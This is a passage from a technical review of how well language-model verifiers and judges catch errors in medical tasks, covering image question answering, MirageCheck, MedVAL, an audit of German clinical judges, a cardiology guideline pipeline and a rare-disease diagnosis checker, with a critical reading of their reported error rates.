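Jin and colleagues first suspected that verifiers make little use of the image, which they called the "lazy verifier" hypothesis. In May they reported that image data had less influence inside a model when it checked an answer than when it wrote one, but they noted that this evidence was only correlational. In the revised paper, they test the hypothesis directly and largely drop it.

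In one test, researchers took 2,273 answers that a model had accepted, replaced each image with the most similar one they could find, usually from the same collection and question type, and asked for a new verdict. The models still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers and 79.6% of the correct ones. If the models had relied on what the original images showed to accept the correct answers, they should have rejected far more of those answers after the swap.

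The images had some influence, since about a quarter of the verdicts changed, but that influence barely depended on whether the answer was right. A similar image may show the same organ or disease, in which case the old verdict would still be reasonable. The test therefore can't show that the models ignored the image.

Another possibility is that the models looked at the wrong part of the image. The SLAKE collection has boxes drawn around the relevant area of each image. Marking the box on the image lowered the models' acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4 points. Cropping the image to the box lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct answers by 23.8 points. Neither change clearly helped the models tell right from wrong, although with only 42 images the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

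When the proposed answer was wrong, hiding it and asking the model the question afresh rarely produced the right one. In 79% of these cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count in the appendix, of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%. Another 16.0% of the new answers were wrong in a different way or unclear, and only 8.3% were correct. This suggests that reading a proposed answer such as "pneumonia" is not the main reason a model wrongly sees pneumonia in an image.

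The proposed answer still strongly influences the verdict. Phi-4-Multimodal was given 255 pairs of competing answers to the same question about the same image, and it judged each answer separately. It accepted both answers in 73% of the pairs. In 68 of the pairs the answers were yes and no, and it accepted both in 63 of those.

These results would make sense if the models usually can't determine the correct answer from the image. Such a model has no basis for rejecting a plausible suggestion, and when asked again without the suggestion, it repeats its earlier guess. Hiding the suggestion prevents the model from simply agreeing with it, but doesn't help the model find the correct answer.

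### Five rounds of self-correction

Developers often use a model's verdict on its own answer as feedback. The model answers, a fresh copy checks the answer, and the model uses the copy's verdict and explanation to revise its answer before the next check. Developers hope that several rounds will find mistakes that one round missed.

In the May version, after four rounds of revision, these models had corrected only 2.2% to 3.8% of the answers that were wrong at the start, depending on the type of question. Between 69.5% and 87.1% of those answers were still wrong and had the verifier's approval. Once the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the model receives an explanation of why it was supposedly right and is unlikely to change it. The verifier then checks much the same answer in the next round and tends to accept it again.

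The revised paper reports five-round runs on 696 questions for each model. Depending on the model, 75.9% to 98.5% of the runs that began with a wrong answer included at least one false acceptance. These percentages could be high even if errors didn't persist from round to round. A verifier that accepted a wrong answer half the time, independently in each round, would do so at least once in 97% of five-round runs. The May figures on final answers are better evidence that errors persist.

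The loop also lowered final accuracy for five of the six models, by as much as 17.2 points for Qwen3-VL. Accepting a wrong answer does not itself lower accuracy, so the models must have changed correct answers into wrong ones. False rejection is a likely reason. Qwen3-VL rejects about 30% of its correct answers, while HuatuoGPT-Vision, whose accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, rejects about 3%.

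### MirageCheck, a repair in three stages

A narrower question might help when repeating the same question doesn't. Jin and colleagues tested this in a small experiment on 40 SLAKE images, where verifiers had to judge, for example, whether a box's centre was on the left or right side of the image. The verifiers gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no help, 44.3% when told the box's true but irrelevant vertical position, and 57.3% when told its horizontal position, which settles the question.

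Jin and colleagues conclude that a verifier needs evidence that separates the proposed answer from its alternatives, and that other information doesn't help. The data support this, and also show that the verifiers are weak. A model that has the box's horizontal position only needs to compare it with the midpoint, but these models still failed in more than 40% of attempts.

Their repair, MirageCheck, has the model find such evidence for itself. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer, which gives a rival answer. Suppose the original answer places a lung nodule in the upper lobe and the rival places it in the lower lobe. The check then has three stages, each in a fresh context:

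- Contrast: the model sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as how high in the lung the nodule lies.
- Measure: the model sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
- Bind: the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was the original, and picks the one that the observation supports.

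MirageCheck keeps the acceptance if the model picks the original answer and withdraws it otherwise. The rival answer only defines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

The strongest competing method was self-grounded verification (SGV), in which the model states its expectations before judging the proposed answer. The paper's main table and its appendix give different averages for what should be the same 30 combinations. The false rejection rates below follow from the published balanced accuracies.

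| Method | False acceptance, main table | False rejection, main table | False acceptance, appendix | False rejection, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 72.9% | 16% | 71.0% | 19% |
| SGV | 58.9% | 26% | 59.4% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 38% | 44.8% | 36% |

The abstract gives a figure of 71.0% for plain self-checking and a 14.6-point reduction in false acceptance for MirageCheck compared with SGV. Both figures match the appendix, but the main table shows a reduction of 19.4 points. Balanced accuracy rises from 57.8% with SGV to 61.2% with MirageCheck in the main table, and from 57.3% to 59.8% in the appendix. The smaller gains are safer to quote until someone explains the mismatch.

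By either count, MirageCheck rejects more than a third of correct answers, roughly twice as many as plain self-checking, so much of its benefit comes from being stricter. If plain self-checking had an adjustable threshold set to reject 38% of correct answers, it would accept about 47% of wrong ones, assuming normally distributed scores. MirageCheck accepts 39.5%. The same calculation with the appendix figures gives 51% for plain self-checking, against 44.8% for MirageCheck. So about 7 points of the reduction in accepted wrong answers come from better discrimination, and the other 20 or more from a stricter threshold.

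Jin and colleagues ran their own check for strictness on one collection, PMC-VQA, by withdrawing acceptances at random. They describe the number of withdrawals as matched to MirageCheck's, but the published rates suggest it was lower. The random control withdrew about 9% of acceptances, while MirageCheck withdrew 19% of the correct ones and 44% of the wrong ones.

On the same collection, withdrawing an acceptance whenever a second answer disagreed with the original lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. MirageCheck also had higher balanced accuracy (64.2% against 58.2%), so its extra stages improve on using a second answer alone.

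MirageCheck needs about nine requests per answer, but its gains don't come simply from asking more often. On two collections, it accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine plain checks accepted 76.0%. This comparison covers fewer than half of the sampled cases, because the others lacked a usable verdict from at least one of the methods tested.

Keeping the answers hidden while the model looks at the image seems to reduce false acceptance slightly. When the researchers showed both answers during the Measure stage, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). Revealing which answer was the original during the Bind stage raised it by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

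On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the five collections, MirageCheck had lower balanced accuracy than SGV for five of the six models. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when the correct answer depends on something outside the image, such as the patient's history or laboratory results. Many hard exam questions depend on these, which may explain the lower accuracy.

Among self-correction runs that began with a wrong answer, MirageCheck lowered the share with at least one false acceptance from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 41.3%. With Qwen3-VL on MedXpertQA, false acceptance fell from 86.6% to 1.3%, but final accuracy also fell slightly, from 26.0% to 25.5%. Telling the model to try again doesn't help much if it can't find the right answer. Rejecting a wrong answer prevents harm only if the system then withholds the answer or sends it to a person.

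### When checking is easier than solving

Self-checking relies on correct answers being easier to recognise than to produce. This is true of sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. For a medical question, it depends on what the check involves.

Lu and colleagues compared subjects by how much a verifier reduces the share of wrong answers, measured as the base error rate minus the selective error. The reduction was larger for sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for general knowledge, specialised science and social science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Medical image questions look much more like the second group, because a model checking whether a slide shows a tumour has to repeat what it did to answer the question.

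Models that reason at length may gain even less from checking themselves, because they have already done some checking while answering. Lu and colleagues searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check added almost nothing for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models.

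Clear rules might make medical checking easier, even without a formal shortcut. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a system that decides whether a statement follows from a short clinical text, contradicts it or does neither. The system identifies the kind of reasoning the case needs, then follows a written procedure for that kind. A verifier checks the reasoning against the text and the procedure, and a last step corrects any faults the verifier reports.

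In the first version, from September 2025, verifiers judged causal reasoning with 98% to 100% accuracy, which seemed to show that rules can make checking very easy. A typical rule is that an outcome can't be attributed to a treatment without a comparison group. Accuracy was only 20% to 60% on compositional reasoning, which involves judging whether several factors, such as a drug, its dose and its schedule, are acceptable together.

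In January 2026 Jullien and colleagues replaced the near-perfect result with weaker results from a larger test of 200 cases, using GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Kind of reasoning | Answers correct before checking | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the severity and likelihood of a risk | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Judging whether evidence supports a claim | 69.6% | 64.9% |
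| Cause and effect | 39.7% | 54.1% |
| Several factors in combination | 23.7% | 47.2% |

The verifier's verdicts on causal reasoning are now only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Its 92.4% accuracy on risk is barely above the 91.6% or so it would score by accepting every answer. On compositional reasoning it scores 47.2%, far below the roughly 76% it would get by rejecting every answer. These comparisons only count whether it correctly judges the final answer, but it also judges the reasoning, so some of its apparent mistakes may be fair objections to faulty steps.

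Jullien and colleagues don't give a false acceptance rate, but their figures set a minimum for it. GPT-4.1 answered about 30% of the cases wrongly and, as the verifier, rejected 17.4% of all answers. Even if every rejection had caught a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 would still have accepted about 42% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 17% for GPT-5.1, which rejected many more answers.

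Corrections based on these verdicts raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. They raised accuracy on causal reasoning by an average of 6.9 points. But when GPT-5.1 judged whether evidence supported a claim, they lowered its accuracy from 53.6% to 38.0%. As in the image loops, the model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

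## Checking clinical text against physicians' judgement: MedVAL and general-purpose judges

Much of the text that hospitals want language models to write, such as summaries of radiology reports or translations of hospital notes, has no answer key. A verifier can instead check the text against its source document for invented findings, omissions and misplaced certainty. Researchers can then test the verifier by comparing its judgements with those of physicians who have read both documents.

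A verifier can miss a serious error even when it has the source text. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray report that notes no opacity "to suggest a pneumonia". A model's summary of the report includes the words "suggestive of pneumonia". A physician graded the summary as high risk, but GPT-4o graded it as low risk, which would have let it through. After training with MedVAL, the method the paper introduces, GPT-4o also graded it as high risk.

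### Training without physicians' labels

MedVAL needs no physicians to label its training data. A generator model produces a clean text from a medical source, or uses an expert's version if one exists. It then writes a second version with errors of a randomly chosen severity, δ, which can be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A validator model reads the source and each version, without knowing δ, and estimates how severe the errors are. GPT-4o was both the generator and the validator in the main experiments.

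The method keeps a pair of texts only if the validator's estimates roughly match what the generator was told to do. If *v*₀ is the estimate for the clean text and *v*₁ the estimate for the corrupted one, the pair's score is

*M* = 1 − [*v*₀² + (*v*₁ − δ)² + (*v*₁ − *v*₀ − δ)²] / 6

The first two terms penalise wrong estimates for each text, and the third penalises a wrong difference between them. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues kept pairs that scored at least 0.9, which left 1,131 of 2,000 examples, and trained smaller models to reproduce the validator's grades.

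The filter can keep a pair even when the validator's grade doesn't match the error the generator was told to plant. Suppose the generator was told to plant a moderate error (δ = 0.67), and the validator gives the clean text 0 and the corrupted one 0.33, the grade for low risk. The score is 0.96, so the pair stays in the training set and the corrupted text is labelled low risk. That label may be right, because generators don't always follow such instructions. But if it is wrong, the new verifier learns to accept an unsafe text. If the validator missed the error and gave the corrupted text 0, the score would be 0.85 and the pair would be dropped. The training set therefore also lacks many of the errors that GPT-4o fails to detect.

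Most of the benefit for small models came from training on GPT-4o's grades. Qwen3-4B's average F1 score over the four severity grades rose from 42.8% to 51.1% when it trained on all of GPT-4o's grades, and to 52.7% with the filter. The filter mattered more for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 33.4% without it and 42.9% with it.

### Four levels and one cut-off

The four severities correspond to risk levels that Aali and colleagues defined with their physicians.

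| Level | Risk | What should happen to the text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed | Safe |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional | Safe |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required | Unsafe |
| 4 | High | Expert must rewrite it | Unsafe |

Texts graded level 1 or 2 are accepted, and those graded level 3 or 4 are rejected. Confusing level 1 with level 2 lowers a verifier's four-level score without changing which texts it accepts, but grading a level 3 text as level 2 is a false acceptance.

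The released test set, *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026), contains 840 texts that language models wrote for six tasks. Twelve physicians compared the texts with their sources and graded 373 (44%) as unsafe. The share is high because the prompts asked for moderate or severe errors in about half of the texts. The physicians did not know this, so the labels reflect their own judgement.

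### Texts wrongly passed as safe

Aali and colleagues report that training raised the average F1 score for safe and unsafe verdicts from 66.2% to 82.8% across five models. Their accuracy figures are consistent only if "safe" is the positive class, which makes the false acceptance rate 1 minus their reported specificity. The table's error rates assume this. Llama-3.2-3B's false acceptance rates are calculated from its accuracy, and *d′* from the formula given earlier.

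| Model | False acceptance, before → after | False rejection, before → after | *d′*, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% → 44% | 91% → 8% | 0.4 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 21% | 33% → 21% | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% → 25% | 14% → 16% | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 19% → 17% | 22% → 15% | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14% → 9% | 17% → 21% | 2.1 → 2.1 |

F1 can be badly misleading here. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score from 15.3% to 80.9%, the largest gain of the five models, but the number of unsafe texts it accepted also rose, from about 15 to about 164. The model went from rejecting almost every text to accepting most of them. It became much better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones, but after training it accepted nearly half of the unsafe texts.

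Because of this one model, average false acceptance across the five models rose from 22% to 23%. Across the other four, the average fell from 26% to 18%, which is probably a better guide to how the training affects a model that can already do the task.

Training hardly changed GPT-4o's ability to tell safe texts from unsafe ones. It accepted about 35 of the 373 unsafe texts after training, compared with 52 before, but it also rejected more of the safe ones, so most of the change came from a stricter threshold. A hospital may want a stricter threshold, but it might be able to get one by changing the prompt, without any training.

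Combining the trained GPT-4o with the trained GPT-4o Mini gave the highest accuracy in the study, 84.8%, but the pair accepted 18.5% of unsafe texts. The trained GPT-4o alone accepted about half as many, with an accuracy of 84.3%.

### Small trained models, large general ones and physicians

Aali and colleagues released the trained Qwen3-4B as MedVAL-4B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patient records can stay on site. Its F1 score for classifying texts as safe or unsafe is slightly higher than that of the untrained GPT-4o Mini (82.3% against 80.9%), but it accepts 25% of unsafe texts, compared with 19% for GPT-4o Mini. The two have almost the same *d′*, which means they distinguish safe from unsafe texts about equally well and MedVAL-4B has a more lenient threshold. MedVAL-4B is still worse than the untrained GPT-4o, which accepts 14% of unsafe texts and rejects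 about as many safe ones as MedVAL-4B does. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gap between MedVAL-4B and the best general models is probably wider now.

The study also compares a medical model with the general model it was built from, which the MedPRMBench and medical image tests did not do. Without MedVAL training, MedGemma-27B scored 48.2% on the four risk levels and Gemma-3-27B scored 45.9%, a difference that could be chance, since each score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. MedVAL-4B, about a seventh of their size, scored 52.7%. Training on checking text seems to have helped more than additional medical knowledge, much as it did with reasoning steps. But the paper doesn't give safe and unsafe verdicts for the two larger models, so their false acceptance rates are unknown.

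Two or more physicians graded the same 90 texts, 15 from each task, for comparison with MedVAL. Aali and colleagues report that MedVAL's best performance on those texts was statistically non-inferior to a single physician's, meaning they could rule out that it was worse by more than a set margin. They warn against reading this as general equivalence to experts.

The MedVAL paper also compares the physicians' agreement on safe and unsafe verdicts with the best verifiers' accuracy of over 80%, while noting that these are different measures. The physicians' agreement was 0.754 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Converting the verifiers' published rates to kappa gives about 0.69 for the trained GPT-4o, the best verifier, and 0.59 for the small MedVAL-4B. By this rough comparison, GPT-4o agrees with physicians somewhat less than they agree with one another,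 and MedVAL-4B clearly less.

For each task, the paper gives only each model's F1 score over the four levels, which doesn't distinguish harmless confusions between levels from dangerous ones. It doesn't report how many unsafe texts each model accepted. The table shows the F1 scores alongside the number of unsafe texts and the physicians' agreement on the four levels.

| Task | Unsafe texts | MedVAL-4B, F1 | Trained GPT-4o, F1 | Physicians' agreement (alpha) |
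|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering medication questions | 71 of 135 | 56% | 70% | 0.90 |
| Shortening patients' questions | 49 of 120 | 37% | 36% | 0.56 |
| Summarising radiology findings | 88 of 190 | 56% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Simplifying radiology reports for patients | 71 of 190 | 54% | 61% | 0.87 |
| Translating hospital notes into Spanish | 60 of 120 | 42% | 48% | 0.94 |
| Turning consultations into notes | 34 of 85 | 49% | 67% | 0.83 |

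The low scores on patients' questions are understandable, because physicians didn't agree on those either. Both verifiers' poor results on translation are more worrying, because physicians agreed almost perfectly on that task and put 41% of the translations in the highest risk category. The untrained Claude Sonnet 4 did best on translation, at 55%.

The last three tasks weren't in the training data. Aali and colleagues stress that scores on such tasks rose by an average of 84% in relative terms, but most of that gain came from the two Llama models, which started very low. GPT-4o gained 3% to 10%, and Qwen3-4B's score for checking consultation notes fell from 55% to 49%. On MEDEC, a separate test of finding errors in clinical notes, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%, well below the roughly 84% it scored on MedVAL-Bench.

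### How high agreement hides missed errors

Many studies of medical judges report agreement with physicians instead of error rates. When errors are rare, a judge can agree with physicians very often without catching most of them, which isn't possible when nearly half the texts are unsafe, as in MedVAL-Bench. The table shows three imaginary judges, each checking 100 texts, five of them unsafe. AC1 is another statistic that corrects for chance agreement, designed to stay stable when one verdict is rare.

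| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every text | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 100% | 0% |
| Catches 2 unsafe texts, no false alarms | 97% | 0.56 | 0.97 | 60% | 0% |
| Catches 4 unsafe texts, 10 false alarms | 89% | 0.38 | 0.87 | 20% | 11% |

The third judge catches the most errors but has the lowest agreement. The first judge's kappa shows that it is useless, but the second judge still has a higher kappa than the third, because kappa counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. The first judge's AC1 is 0.95, which by the usual convention counts as almost perfect.

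High agreement is less suspicious when kappa is also high. In one study, a judge for perioperative care (the care given around an operation) agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. If each verdict was either pass or fail, those figures are possible only if physicians failed between a third and two thirds of the texts, so the judge can't have scored well just by passing everything. It could still have missed anywhere from none of the errors, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to as many as 17% of them, if every disagreement was a missed error. Calculating the actual rate would require the number of errors that physicians found and the number that the judge missed.

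### An audit of judges on German clinical text

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, measured missed errors directly. They tested six models on text from a German university hospital. They used only models with public weights because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. The models scored summaries, chose between pairs of discharge summaries, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients.

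The letters explain in plain language the conclusions of a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who use a tumour's genetic profile to recommend treatment. Llama-3.3-70B wrote them without being told to plant errors. Two oncologists marked mistakes in 710 sections, and a section counted as wrong if either of them found a major or critical mistake. This rule suits a safety test, but it means some of the "missed" errors may be ones that only one oncologist saw.

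The best judge, Qwen3-235B, missed 10.2% of the wrong sections (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), which is consistent with about 9 of 88. Pakull and colleagues chose it from 19 combinations of model and prompt because it did best on these same sections, so it would probably miss a larger share of the wrong sections in new letters.

It also flagged many correct sections as wrong. Its AC1 was 0.517, the lowest of any judge. If about 88 of the 710 sections were wrong, this AC1 implies that it flagged roughly a third of the correct ones and that about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. A clinician who reviewed only the flagged sections would still have to read about 280.

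The judge that caught the most errors had the lowest agreement score (AC1). The other judges' median was much higher, at about 0.84, close to the 0.89 between the two oncologists. But only 88 of the 710 sections were wrong, so a judge that passed every section, catching no errors, would have scored about 0.86.

The false acceptance rate depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3-235B missed about 20% of the wrong sections with a plain prompt, 10% when the prompt included the rules used to train the human markers, and 35% when it included example judgments instead. Examples had the opposite effect on the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B, which caught 16.7 percentage points more errors with them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt will produce the same error rate on a different model. With the same rules in the prompt, a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering missed 38%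 of errors, compared with 10% for the plain version, though fewer of its warnings were false.

MedGemma-27B, the only medical model in the audit, missed about 77% of the wrong sections with the plain prompt and 87% with the rules. Reversing the order of two discharge summaries changed its choice in 34% of pairs, the highest rate in the audit, and it also had the strongest preference for text written by a model. Pakull and colleagues conclude that medical training gave no protection against these biases, but the audit, like the MedPRMBench tests, didn't include the general model that its medical model was built from.

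The scoring task suggests that leniency about facts isn't confined to MedGemma. The judge that came closest to the experts on this task, gpt-oss-120b, rated the accuracy of report summaries too generously far more often than too harshly, by 0.66 points on average on a five-point scale. The judges' ratings of summaries also differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous, so disagreement among physicians can't explain these gaps.

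Neither study shows how well a judge trained specifically for checking would do on errors like those in the letters. The audit tested no such judge, and MedVAL's models were tested mostly on text whose writer had been told to make mistakes. There is little other evidence. Of the 49 studies of medical judges covered by a 2026 scoping review, 43 used a general-purpose model and only six used one specialised for medicine.

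## Verifiers inside clinical pipelines: cardiology guidelines and rare diseases

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a system that rewrites any claim its verifier refutes, then audited the verdicts by hand. The test used 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines, and 100 of the questions were about patients from published case reports.

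### One claim's path through the system

Two of the answers contained the same small error. They put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode (a burst of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers) at 175 beats per minute, while the guideline puts it at 170. A claim like this goes through five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer of six or seven sentences from memory, under instructions not to hedge.
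2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It labels each claim as either a guideline fact or a statement about the patient.
3. A search program finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to the claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares the claim with those passages and marks it supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix any refuted claims, and the new version goes back to step 2, up to three times.

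The verifier marked the 175-beat claim as supported, so nothing prompted GPT-5.4 to change it.

The system rewrites an answer only when a claim is refuted, so unverifiable claims stay in. In the questions about patients, it automatically treats every statement about the individual patient as unverifiable. If an answer quotes the guideline correctly but wrongly concludes that the patient qualifies for surgery, the system may never check that conclusion.

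### Errors from splitting and retrieval

Other evidence suggests that splitting an answer into claims is not yet solved, although *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a similar system for biomedical answers, treats it as "a standard and solved step". *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied a widely used splitting method, developed on biographies, to three medical answers, and only 14 of the 75 resulting claims were valid. One sentence said that if the tests were rare, the doctors might recommend a specialist. The method dropped the condition and produced the claim "The tests are rare", which the answer never said. With instructions written for medical text, 28 of 39 claims were valid. The difference is large, though it comes from only three answers.

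Splitting can also turn a sensible sentence into nonsense. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked hospital summaries against patients' records. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, followed by several conditions they had ruled out. The splitting step produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound can't show.

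Larger claims keep their conditions, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim wrong. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) keep the main fact together with its conditions but score each part separately. On biographies, their scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of a method that keeps everything in one sentence (average error 0.082 against 0.090). They didn't test it on medical text, where conditions such as a patient's age or kidney function matter more.

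Retrieval can fail even when the claim is well formed. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts judge the top 16 passages that a standard search found for each of 200 questions. The experts judged 21.8% of the passages relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Searches in the cardiology study probably did better, because its collection was small and checked by hand. But if a search there finds nothing useful, the verifier should mark the claim unverifiable, and the claim then stays in the answer.

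Masimov and colleagues compared four ways of searching the same guidelines. With large passages, the verifier caught 63 true hallucinations, which they define as claims that contradict the guidelines. It caught 72 when tables were split into single recommendations, and 78 when the search was also limited to the right section of the right guideline. Retrieving more passages might also help. In VeriFact, verdicts agreed better with physicians' verdicts as the number of retrieved facts rose to 50, the most Chung and colleagues tried.

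### What the 1.7% leaves out

Masimov and colleagues ran every question three times with each of the four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers. They audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on the first pass and found that 284 were true hallucinations. After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims between them, so the number of wrong claims fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49. The paper reports a roughly tenfold reduction, but that figure compares the 284 claims with the 32 answers.

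The bigger problem is that the 1.7% includes only errors the verifier was still refuting at the end. It leaves out the 175-beat threshold because the verifier had accepted it.

To estimate how many errors the verifier had accepted, the researchers sampled 300 claims it had marked as supported and asked GPT-5.4 to recheck them. GPT-5.4 disputed 11. An internist then reviewed those 11 and 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The internist found that three of the 11 disputed claims and two of the 89 others were wrong.

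The study's statement that 95% of accepted claims were correct is based on a set of 100 claims in which disputed claims are overrepresented. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274 (range 95 to 963).

That would mean roughly one accepted error for every four answers. If the errors were spread at random, about a fifth of answers would contain at least one, with a range of 5% to 39% across the interval. This estimate is rough because errors may cluster and later rewriting may have removed some. The sample also left out unverifiable claims. Still, the 1.7% is best treated as a minimum, and the true share of answers with an error is probably several times higher.

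The same figures suggest a false acceptance rate of roughly 61% (25% to 77%), if the verifier accepted 452 wrong claims and refuted 284. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) reported in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* that an earlier system of the same kind, for cancer guidelines, detected up to 50% of hallucinations.

Masimov and colleagues suggest two ways to catch more hallucinations. One is to run the system three times, which raised the share of known hallucinations caught from about 40% to between 71% and 80%. But each run seems to have generated a new answer, so some errors may simply not have appeared in the other runs, and checking one answer three times could help much less.

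The other is to add GPT-5.4 as a second verifier, since it had refuted three of the five accepted errors that the internist found. That share is also inflated, because the internist saw every claim GPT-5.4 disputed but fewer than a third of those it accepted. With a correction for this, the estimated share falls to about a third.

A simpler check may do better. All five errors were a slightly wrong number, range or strength of recommendation. The researchers think that directly comparing numbers and recommendation wording with the guideline would have caught four of them.

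### Why the verifier refuted correct claims

Depending on the search method, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims the verifier refuted were hallucinations. Of the other 322 refuted claims, 50 were correct according to another source and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. The verifier misjudged the remaining 235, which agreed with the guideline.

Masimov and colleagues think this usually happens when a retrieved passage seems to contradict a claim because of its wording, its units or the patients it covers. For example, a dose limit for one group of patients can seem to contradict a correct limit for another. The explanation is plausible, but they classified the causes of the true hallucinations, not of these 235 mistakes. Passages from the wrong section can't be the main cause, because limiting the search to the right section reduced the refutations that weren't true hallucinations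 only from 82 to 76, out of 154 each time.

Some of the 235 claims labelled as verifier errors may have been real hallucinations. GPT-5.4, given the same passages, also refuted 113 of them. The internist reviewed the claims labelled as true hallucinations, but the study describes no such review for these 235. Even if all 113 were real hallucinations, about a third of the verifier's refutations would still be wrong.

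The two models agreed on 74.2% of all 906 verdicts that GPT-5.4 repeated (kappa 0.505). Most of the disagreement was about refutations. GPT-5.4 disputed 37% of the refutations, compared with 4% of the acceptances.

Wrong refutations do more damage here than in a system that only shows a warning, because GPT-5.4 then has to fix a fault that doesn't exist. The researchers grouped repeated claims together and followed what happened to each group:

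| Outcome | True hallucinations (59) | Correct claims wrongly refuted (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed | 2 | 5 |

For every five hallucinations the system fixed, it turned about two correct claims into errors. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 known errors left in the final answers. The models that revised their answers about medical images likewise did some of their harm by changing things that were already right.

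Agreement between search methods could help reduce this harm. Claims refuted under all four methods were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims refuted under only one. A hospital could also send refuted claims to a clinician instead of rewriting them automatically. With only about one refuted claim for every three answers, the extra work might be manageable.

### CausalOdyssey: judging a rare-disease diagnosis

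Most individual claims in the cardiology answers were correct, but a computer's first suggestion for a rare disease is much more likely to be wrong. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) tested a system on 1,122 patients from four public collections, with each patient described by standard codes for symptoms and findings. A rule-based search picks 30 candidate diseases, and Google's open model Gemma 4 26B helps rank them.

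The verifier examines only the top-ranked disease. A program first checks three things: which typical features of the disease are missing from the patient's record, which findings the disease doesn't explain, and whether the biological pathways cited in support are linked to the disease. Gemma then reads the results in a separate call and returns "confirm", "flag" or "refute". Its verdict doesn't change the ranking.

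Chen reports verdicts for 1,108 patients. The patient counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Verdict | Patients | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 638 | 328 | 310 | 51.4% |
| Flag | 330 | 51 | 279 | 15.5% |
| Refute | 140 | 17 | 123 | 12.1% |
| Total | 1,108 | 396 | 712 | about 36% |

The verifier confirmed 328 of the 396 correct diagnoses and 310 of the 712 wrong ones. If confirming a diagnosis counts as accepting it, the verifier's false acceptance rate is about 44% and its false rejection rate is about 17%.

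A clinician who sees "confirm" should therefore still treat the diagnosis as about equally likely to be right or wrong. "Flag" and "refute" mean nearly the same thing, since the difference between 15.5% and 12.1% could easily be due to chance. Chen recommends widening the search for a diagnosis after either one.

Neither verdict rules the disease out, since about one in eight refuted diagnoses was correct. A patient's record may also lack a typical feature because nobody looked for it, so checking for that feature would be a sensible next step.

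Moving down the list often won't help, because the right disease wasn't among the 30 candidates for 30% of all patients, and the verifier can't add a disease that the search missed. These patients account for nearly half of the wrong diagnoses.

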